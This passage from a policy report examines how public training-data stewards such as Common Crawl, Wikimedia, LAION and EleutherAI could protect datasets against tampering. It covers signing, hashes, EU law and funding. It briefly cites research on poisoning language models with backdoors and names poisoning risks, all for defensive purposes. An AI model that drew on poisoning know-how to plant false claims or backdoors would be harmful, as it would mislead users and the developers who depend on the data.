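A refiner could also use SLSA to document how it made a dataset. The standard calls the process of turning source code into a finished program a build, and a refiner's filtering run is similar. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

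| Level | What the producer provides | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the files were made, possibly unsigned | Some mistakes; anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A record that a hosted service creates and signs | Changes after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates each build and protects its signing key | Most changes during the build, including by insiders |

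One of SLSA's examples closely resembles the risk to Common Crawl's storage. Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, kept a file in storage for customers to download, and an attacker used leaked credentials to replace it. A signed record would have shown that the replacement had not come from the normal build.

A dataset's high SLSA level does not extend to its sources. FineWeb could reach level 3 while the Common Crawl files it is built from had no protection. SLSA also does not assess whether the producer is honest or the code is good.

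### Labels for datasets

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines a simpler kind of record, a standard way to list a dataset's name, creator, licence, files and origins so that software can read them. *Croissant* (2024) reports that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, another dataset-sharing site, had already adopted the format.

Croissant metadata can include each file's SHA-256 hash but doesn't have to. MLCommons strongly recommends the hash for datasets with numbered versions and advises against it for files that are still changing. This advice would suit Common Crawl, which adds new crawls but rarely changes old ones. Under the specification, a steward who alters an old file should assign a new version number.

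The specification also shows how easily people can fill in such labels without checking them. Its opening example labels two 32-character values as SHA-256 hashes. A SHA-256 hash written in this form has 64 characters, so a program that tried to verify these files would reject them.

Software has similar ingredient lists, and Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, report that the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for training data. But of the 3,859 AI applications that Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected from Hugging Face for *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, only 308 (8%) directly mentioned their datasets. A steward's warning is of little use to someone who does not know that their application depends on the steward's data.

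### The 2025 government guidance

The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other US agencies and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and power companies, but parts of it apply to data stewards.

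The agencies ask stewards that publish lists of links to provide a hash for every item, check the links periodically, and remove or review anything that has changed. They ask Wikipedia and similar sites to copy pages in random order or allow time for review before release. Whoever creates or revises a dataset should sign it with a method that future quantum computers could not break.

Organisations that download data should discard anything that fails a hash check, sign what they keep, and store it in an append-only database. If that database fails its own check before a training run, they should stop the run and investigate.

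Most of this is sound, and much of it follows Carlini and colleagues' proposals. Some of it is less realistic for small stewards. The agencies want them to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. If Common Crawl's staff of about 18 each checked one page a second for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, they would need more than 18 years to check the 2.2 billion pages in November's crawl. Common Crawl could certify how it collected the pages, but not that they are accurate.

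Research has also weakened the case for the agencies' recommendation to add clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment, published five months later, suggests that developers should not rely on this to protect against backdoors, though it may still help against false claims on a well-covered subject.

The agencies also advise organisations to use only Wikipedia dumps that a trusted party has verified. No organisation appears to offer this service.

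### Why labs still have to filter

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its content is true. If Common Crawl signed its November crawl, the signature would cover both a museum's accurate history and a propaganda site's false article. A signed 2018 dump of the Croatian Wikipedia would have been authentic, but it would still have misdescribed a concentration camp. The NSA and its partners make the same point about signed labels on images and video, which record a file's origin and edits.

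Stewards could remove more false material, but asking them to judge truth would give a few people great power over what models learn. Removing that material would also make the data less useful to researchers who study propaganda or spam. AI developers are better placed to decide what suits a particular model, and only they can test the result.

A lab therefore has to count independent publishers instead of websites when many pages make the same claim. It also has to look for text that human readers cannot see, and check claims about important subjects such as medicine against reliable references. It should also test whether small changes in its data change how the finished model behaves. Automatic filters will miss some tampering, and the agencies describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

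If a lab keeps the exact data it trained on, with hashes and source addresses, it can establish whether a model learned from a file that a steward later reports as bad. Without those records, the lab might have to guess or retrain unnecessarily.

### What stewards use in 2026

None of the four stewards appears to sign its datasets, although the tools are free.

| Steward | Hashes | Copies elsewhere | Main gap |
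|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia | SHA-256 for the new exports | Universities and other organisations | No review period before a dump |
| Common Crawl | Hashes of individual pages inside the archive files | Hugging Face, for 2026 crawls only | No apparent signed list of whole files |
| LAION | Hashes of original images, which users can choose to check | No official mirror apparent | Captions have no independent check |
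| EleutherAI | Depends mainly on Hugging Face's version records | No official mirror apparent | The host holds both the files and their history |

Common Crawl's page hashes detect accidental damage, but someone who could replace an archive file could also rewrite the hashes inside it. Common Crawl publishes a list of file locations with each crawl, so adding each file's hash to that list would be a small change for users.

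### Matching protections to failures

In the table below, "yes" means the protection stops or reveals the failure if somebody carries out the check. A dash means the protection gives little or no help.

| Failure | Hashes | Signed list | Delayed dump | Two-person approval | Public log | Mirror with old versions | Rebuild | Lab's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture at a listed address changes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
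| Dump contains brief vandalism | – | – | Mostly | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Open web contains false pages | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Group controls a Wikipedia edition | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Thief with an upload key changes an old file | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Insider changes data before release | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
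| One lab receives a different version | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| File is damaged in storage or transit | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Steward releases a faulty file by mistake | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The protections work best against changes to published files. They help least against false pages and captured editions, because in those cases the steward is accurately publishing what other people wrote.

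A steward with fewer than 20 staff does not need every column. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. **A signed list of SHA-256 hashes for every release.** The person or program that uploads files should not hold the signing key. An index dataset also needs a hash for each linked item, and its download program should check these by default.
2. **Copies of that list outside the steward's control.** A public log and two universities would be enough, and would cost almost nothing.
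3. **Two people to replace a published file.** Both should use two-factor authentication, and an alert should go to a third person whenever an old file changes.
4. **A comparison with the previous release before publication.** Software can compare file sizes, page counts, languages and the largest sources, and hold back anything unusual for a person to examine. Wikimedia should also wait a day for editors' corrections.
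5. **Old versions and a public record of changes.** Users can then return to an earlier copy after an intrusion, except where the steward has removed harmful material.

One or two engineers could probably set up most of this within a few months because it relies on existing tools. A small steward could postpone a full mirror or a level 3 build service until it had more money, and outside researchers could rebuild samples without the steward's help.

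## Who should be responsible for protecting these sources, and who should pay?

One or two engineers could set up the basic protections for a data steward in a few months, so the harder problem is deciding who should be responsible for the work and who should pay for it. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but they mostly bind companies that sell AI models or software and place few duties on a nonprofit that publishes only data. AI developers have the strongest reason to pay, because they gain the most from the data and can best afford to protect it.

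### The AI Act's summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that this includes developers who release their models under open licences. *Recital 104* says such developers should be excused from some of the Act's other transparency rules, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A company that doesn't publish a proper summary can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

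In its form, the Commission asks developers to name and link to every large public dataset they used, and gives snapshots of Common Crawl as an example. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the developer used. This threshold can exclude a small source that developers trust. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in training GPT-3, but Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the public text assembled for the model. If the form had existed then, OpenAI could have covered Wikipedia with a general description.

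The form does not ask for hashes either. If Common Crawl found that someone had tampered with its November crawl, the summaries would help it work out which developers to warn, but they might not show who had used that particular crawl. This would still be an improvement, because Common Crawl currently can't identify most of its users.

Developers who run their own crawlers must list the top 10% of websites they copied, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. A propaganda network that spread its articles over 150 websites might not appear on either list.

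Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. That month *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complained that even the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were very hard to find. The Lab has since found 80 summaries, which its *GPAI Training Transparency* page criticises as vague and incomplete. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The prospect of fines seems to have produced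 more summaries, though not necessarily good ones. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

These duties do not extend to the stewards. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that people who openly publish AI components other than models should not have to meet the requirements that apply along the supply chain. It only encourages them to document their work. *Recital 103* counts data among these components, but excludes anything the publisher charges for or otherwise makes money from.

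Wikimedia Enterprise charges for its feed of encyclopedia articles, so it could have a limited duty under the AI Act. The Act requires suppliers to make a written agreement with a company that builds their components into a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. It is unclear whether the feed counts as such a component. The EU has also postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

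A steward can also become a model provider by training a model. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough threshold. EleutherAI's Common Pile project trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 8 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's "stewards"

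The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in Europe. It sets lighter rules for *open-source software stewards*, which are organisations that give sustained support to particular open-source programs intended for commercial use and ensure that those programs remain viable. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report attacks that exploit flaws in software it helps to develop. The European Commission notes that stewards do not face administrative fines. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious incidents since 11 September 2026.

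A nonprofit that publishes only data very probably falls outside the Act, which defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this generally means machine code or source code. LAION's table of links and captions is neither. Common Crawl's archive contains code from billions of web pages, but as a record of those pages rather than as programs for people to run. One recital describes openly shared "software and data" favourably, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree.

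The Wikimedia Foundation may also have duties for its software. It maintains MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia, and some companies build commercial products on MediaWiki, so the Foundation may well qualify as a software steward. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *OSS and the CRA* (2025) stresses that nobody becomes a steward by default and that many projects will have no steward.

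Only an organisation can be a software steward. The individuals who mainly developed img2dataset and Trafilatura, which help turn web pages into training data, therefore have none of a steward's duties, even though AI labs run these programs on their own machines. It would be unfair to make a volunteer answer to a regulator, but the rule may leave nobody legally responsible for the security of programs that depend on one person.

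Companies must check the open-source components they build into their products, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance. This requirement probably doesn't cover a program that a lab uses only to prepare training data, because the program doesn't become part of what the customer receives.

Orrick reports that, under the guidance, asking for donations does not make free software commercial, even if the donations exceed the software's costs, unless they amount to a price for access. A nonprofit can therefore usually accept an AI company's gift without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

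### Other laws and company policies

Data protection law comes closest to giving data stewards a security duty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that control personal data to protect it, including against unauthorised changes, and the UK has kept the same rule. LAION clearly has to comply because it is in Germany. Common Crawl's position is less certain, because the GDPR covers a foreign organisation only if it offers goods or services to people in Europe or monitors their behaviour. The law is also limited to protecting the people described in the data, not the models trained on it. Someone who added a false claim about a drug to a dataset might harm many patients without affecting anyone's personal data.

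In the United States, recent state laws on AI also focus on developers. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Another California law requires the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights. Neither law is aimed at charities that supply data. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that break their security promises, generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits.

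In a voluntary code on AI security published in January 2025, the British government asked developers to record where and when they obtained public training data, because they may learn only after training that someone had poisoned it. Sheh and Geappen found that the main US framework for managing AI risks, also voluntary, mentions supply chains only in passing, while under a voluntary Australian standard for government AI, agencies should manage the security and traceability of their data supply.

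AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety policies that concentrate on what a model could help someone do and on preventing the theft of its weights. Theft is a serious danger, but protecting the weights does not help if the training data was already bad. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models goes further by including checks for tampering with training data among its security measures.

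### Four ways to pay for protection

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Results so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies | The steward, unless donors attach conditions | Companies that choose to | Helped Common Crawl grow from three staff to about 18 | Each company can leave the cost to its rivals |
| Paid access | The steward sets the terms | Customers | Wikimedia Enterprise covers its costs | People who can't pay may get a worse service |
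| Public funding | An agency chooses the projects | Taxpayers | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency put over €23 million into about 60 projects by late 2024 | Grants end and governments change priorities |
| Member-governed bodies | Contributors or members | Grants, members or buyers | Mozilla Data Collective offers hundreds of datasets | Too small to replace a web crawl |

Companies have given money to protect shared software, but often only after a disaster. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that a large share of websites relied on. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected software.

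AI companies could create a similar fund for data before anything goes wrong. It could pay for two security engineers each at Common Crawl, LAION and EleutherAI, while Wikimedia could pay for its own. At $250,000 a year per engineer, the fund would need $1.5 million a year, or $250,000 from each of the six companies that *The Atlantic* named as users of Common Crawl's archive. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl that much in 2024. A shared fund would give each donor less influence, because a steward would not lose its engineers whenever one company withdrew. Companies could still refuse to join, so the fund would reduce the free-rider problem without solving it.

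Paid access works for Wikimedia because its customers want fresh data and a reliable service. But paid access could do harm if Wikimedia reserved its security improvements for those customers. If only they received text that editors had time to correct, universities and small companies would train on the riskier version. The Foundation should therefore sell speed and convenience, and give everyone the hashes and the reviewed dumps.

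Some website owners want to make AI companies pay by charging crawlers for each page they copy. The Stack's *Mass roll-out of pay-per-crawl popups won't save the internet* reports that Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used open licences, has warned that this could block lawful access in the public interest. For example, if every site had charged Common Crawl a tenth of a cent per page, the 2.2 billion pages in its November crawl would have cost $2.2 million, far more than it spent in all of 2024. A large AI company could easily pay that, but the charges could end the free alternative that Common Crawl provides to AI companies' private crawls.

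Germany has the best-known model for public funding. In 2022, its government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, to pay for work on free software that many people depend on. The Fund gave €1 million to GNOME, which makes a desktop system for Linux, for work that included security and accessibility. The Agency pays for agreed tasks, which would suit data stewards because signing releases and keeping independent copies are specific jobs that someone can check. But it mainly supports software, so it could fund Trafilatura more easily than Common Crawl's archive.

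The EU also funded CommonsDB, a pilot project that, according to Common Crawl, registered almost 6.5 million works that anyone may reuse, against a target of 5 million. Each entry has a code computed from the work and a signed statement of the work's legal status, so separate organisations can compare their records without a central authority to issue identifiers. The project took 18 months and held its final conference in September 2026. The registry is still small, with about one work for every 850 image links in Re-LAION-5B. Its entries will also need correcting after the grant ends, and public bodies often find it easier to start something new than to pay for years of maintenance.

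Member-governed bodies include data trusts, in which a trustee has a legal duty to act for the people whose data it holds, and data cooperatives, which belong to their members, as credit unions do. Garrido-Merchán argues that these bodies become unstable if members can take from them without contributing, and that their rules should therefore require contributions of money, labour or materials. Common Crawl and LAION do not require their users to contribute.

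Mozilla Data Collective, which Mozilla launched in 2025, lets communities decide who may use their datasets, for what purpose and whether to charge. Since October 2025 it has been the only official source of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech. Users must have an account and accept the terms, so Mozilla can contact them if a dataset has to be withdrawn, which Common Crawl can't do. But having a single official source also means there are fewer independent copies to compare.

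Mozilla still appears to run the platform, so contributors have more control over their own datasets than over the institution. This arrangement works best for material that people knowingly contribute, such as recordings in a minority language. It would be much harder to extend to the millions of website owners whose pages Common Crawl copies.

### The October 2026 principles

Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, a US group that campaigns for an open internet, published the joint proposal *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) in October 2026. They argue that AI has broken an old exchange in which websites supplied content and platforms sent them readers and credit. They propose principles for repairing it, and say governments should encourage or, where necessary, require AI developers and rights holders to change.

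The principles respond to two opposite pressures. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call the first *extractive enclosure*, in which powerful companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and then use exclusive deals to keep others from the best of it. The second is *defensive enclosure*, in which publishers respond with blocks, lawsuits and licence fees. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that the result may suit large AI companies and large publishers while excluding everyone else.

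This is a useful test for any funding plan. A licence between one AI company and one newspaper pays the newspaper but adds nothing to Common Crawl or Wikipedia, and an exclusive licence takes material away from other developers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir also cite a TollBit report that 30% of scrapes ignored explicit instructions in robots.txt. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI crawlers, so it has an interest in a high number. But if the figure is roughly right, crawlers that follow robots.txt, such as Common Crawl's, are losing access partly because some companies ignore it.

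### Should governments treat these sources as critical infrastructure?

Governments give special protection to systems whose failure would harm the whole country, such as power grids and water supplies. Britain added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in 2024, partly so it could help their operators during an attack. A small charity can't expect to defend itself alone against a foreign government, and extending this protection to data stewards could bring them money, free security tests and warnings from intelligence agencies.

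American elections show the benefits and risks of government help. In January 2017 the US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure after Russian interference in the previous year's election. State officials objected because they feared a federal takeover of elections, which states run. Participation was voluntary, and no takeover followed. States received free security scans and a centre for sharing warnings, and in 2018 Congress gave them $380 million for election improvements, including security. But in 2025 a new administration stopped funding the centre. An organisation that relies on such help may lose it for reasons unrelated to its own security.

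State control is a more serious worry for Wikipedia than it was for election officials, who are already part of government. US politicians have asked the Wikimedia Foundation to identify editors, and an Indian court made it remove an article worldwide. If the law classified Wikipedia as critical infrastructure, an official could describe the next such request as a security measure. Governments that want to control what people read could also copy the classification and apply it less scrupulously.

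Volunteers might not be able to follow the rules either. Laws on critical infrastructure often require an operator to report a serious incident within a day or so. The Wikimedia Foundation could manage this, but LAION, whose organisational lead is a schoolteacher, might not. If a missed deadline could lead to a fine, LAION might sensibly stop publishing. Other stewards might limit downloads to approved users, who would be easier to monitor. Students and small companies would probably lose access first.

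Careful drafting can avoid some of this. Open-source groups feared that the first version of the Cyber Resilience Act would treat charities like software companies, and the EU then created the lighter category without fines. A similar law for data could offer help to any steward that asked and require only a security contact and a signed list of files.

A more basic objection is that critical infrastructure usually means something people cannot do without for long. If Common Crawl went offline for a month, existing AI models would keep working and most labs would still have their copies of older crawls. The greater danger is that someone alters the data without anyone noticing, which rules designed to keep a service running don't address very well. Governments would do better to pay for independent copies, security reviews and checks of published files, without giving the stewards a new legal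 status. Wikipedia has a stronger claim to special protection because hundreds of millions of people read it directly, but it also has the most to lose from state control.

### Should the labs be responsible instead?

Another view is that stewards should publish what they can without guaranteeing its quality, and AI labs should protect themselves. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For poisoned data, that will often be the lab, which has far more money than a charity and can filter the data, store a verified copy or collect its own. Making the steward liable might persuade it to stop publishing.

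Sheh and Geappen compare AI data to food. A food manufacturer records the batch number of each ingredient so that, if one turns out to be contaminated, it can recall the right products and tell the supplier, who can then warn other customers. The comparison supports making labs responsible for their models, but it also shows that labs can't do the whole job, because they can't trace a bad batch if the supplier never labelled it.

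Some faults also take much less work to fix at the source. Wikimedia can help everyone who downloads a dump by waiting a day before releasing it; otherwise, each developer has to compare millions of articles with later corrections. And a lab can't put an honest administrator in charge of a captured Wikipedia language edition or stop a thief from using Common Crawl's upload key.

Private collection would be worst for people outside the large labs. Storing a single Common Crawl archive costs about $30,000 a year at Amazon's list price, not counting the machines and engineers needed to collect it. A university group might manage one archive but not a new one every month. It would also have to persuade website owners to admit another crawler, and sites such as Wikipedia would have to pay to serve more automated visits. If the large labs stopped using the public archive, they would have less reason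 to support it, and any errors they found would stay in their private records. Small developers would then depend on a source that fewer people were checking.

Labs should be responsible for what they train on, and stewards for making sure the files they publish are the ones they intended to publish. Labs would need to keep records of their data, filter it and test their models. Stewards would sign their releases, control who can replace them and report known faults. Hosts such as Amazon and Hugging Face would protect the accounts and machines used to deliver the files.

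A lab that finds tampering should also have to tell the steward. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires a manufacturer that discovers a flaw in an open-source software component to report it to whoever maintains it. The European Union can also create voluntary programmes in which users or other outsiders assess the security of free software. A similar programme for data could let a lab or university check each Wikipedia dump and publish the result. The large labs probably do some of this checking already, so sharing their results would cost them little, and it would help developers who can't afford to do the checks themselves.

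Lawmakers could limit any compulsory duties to the largest developers, which the AI Act already treats separately. A university could then meet a reasonable standard by using a signed release and recording the version. The shared fund would pay for the stewards' engineers. Public money would be better spent on work that AI companies have little commercial reason to support, such as finding experienced editors to review a Wikipedia edition in a language with few speakers.
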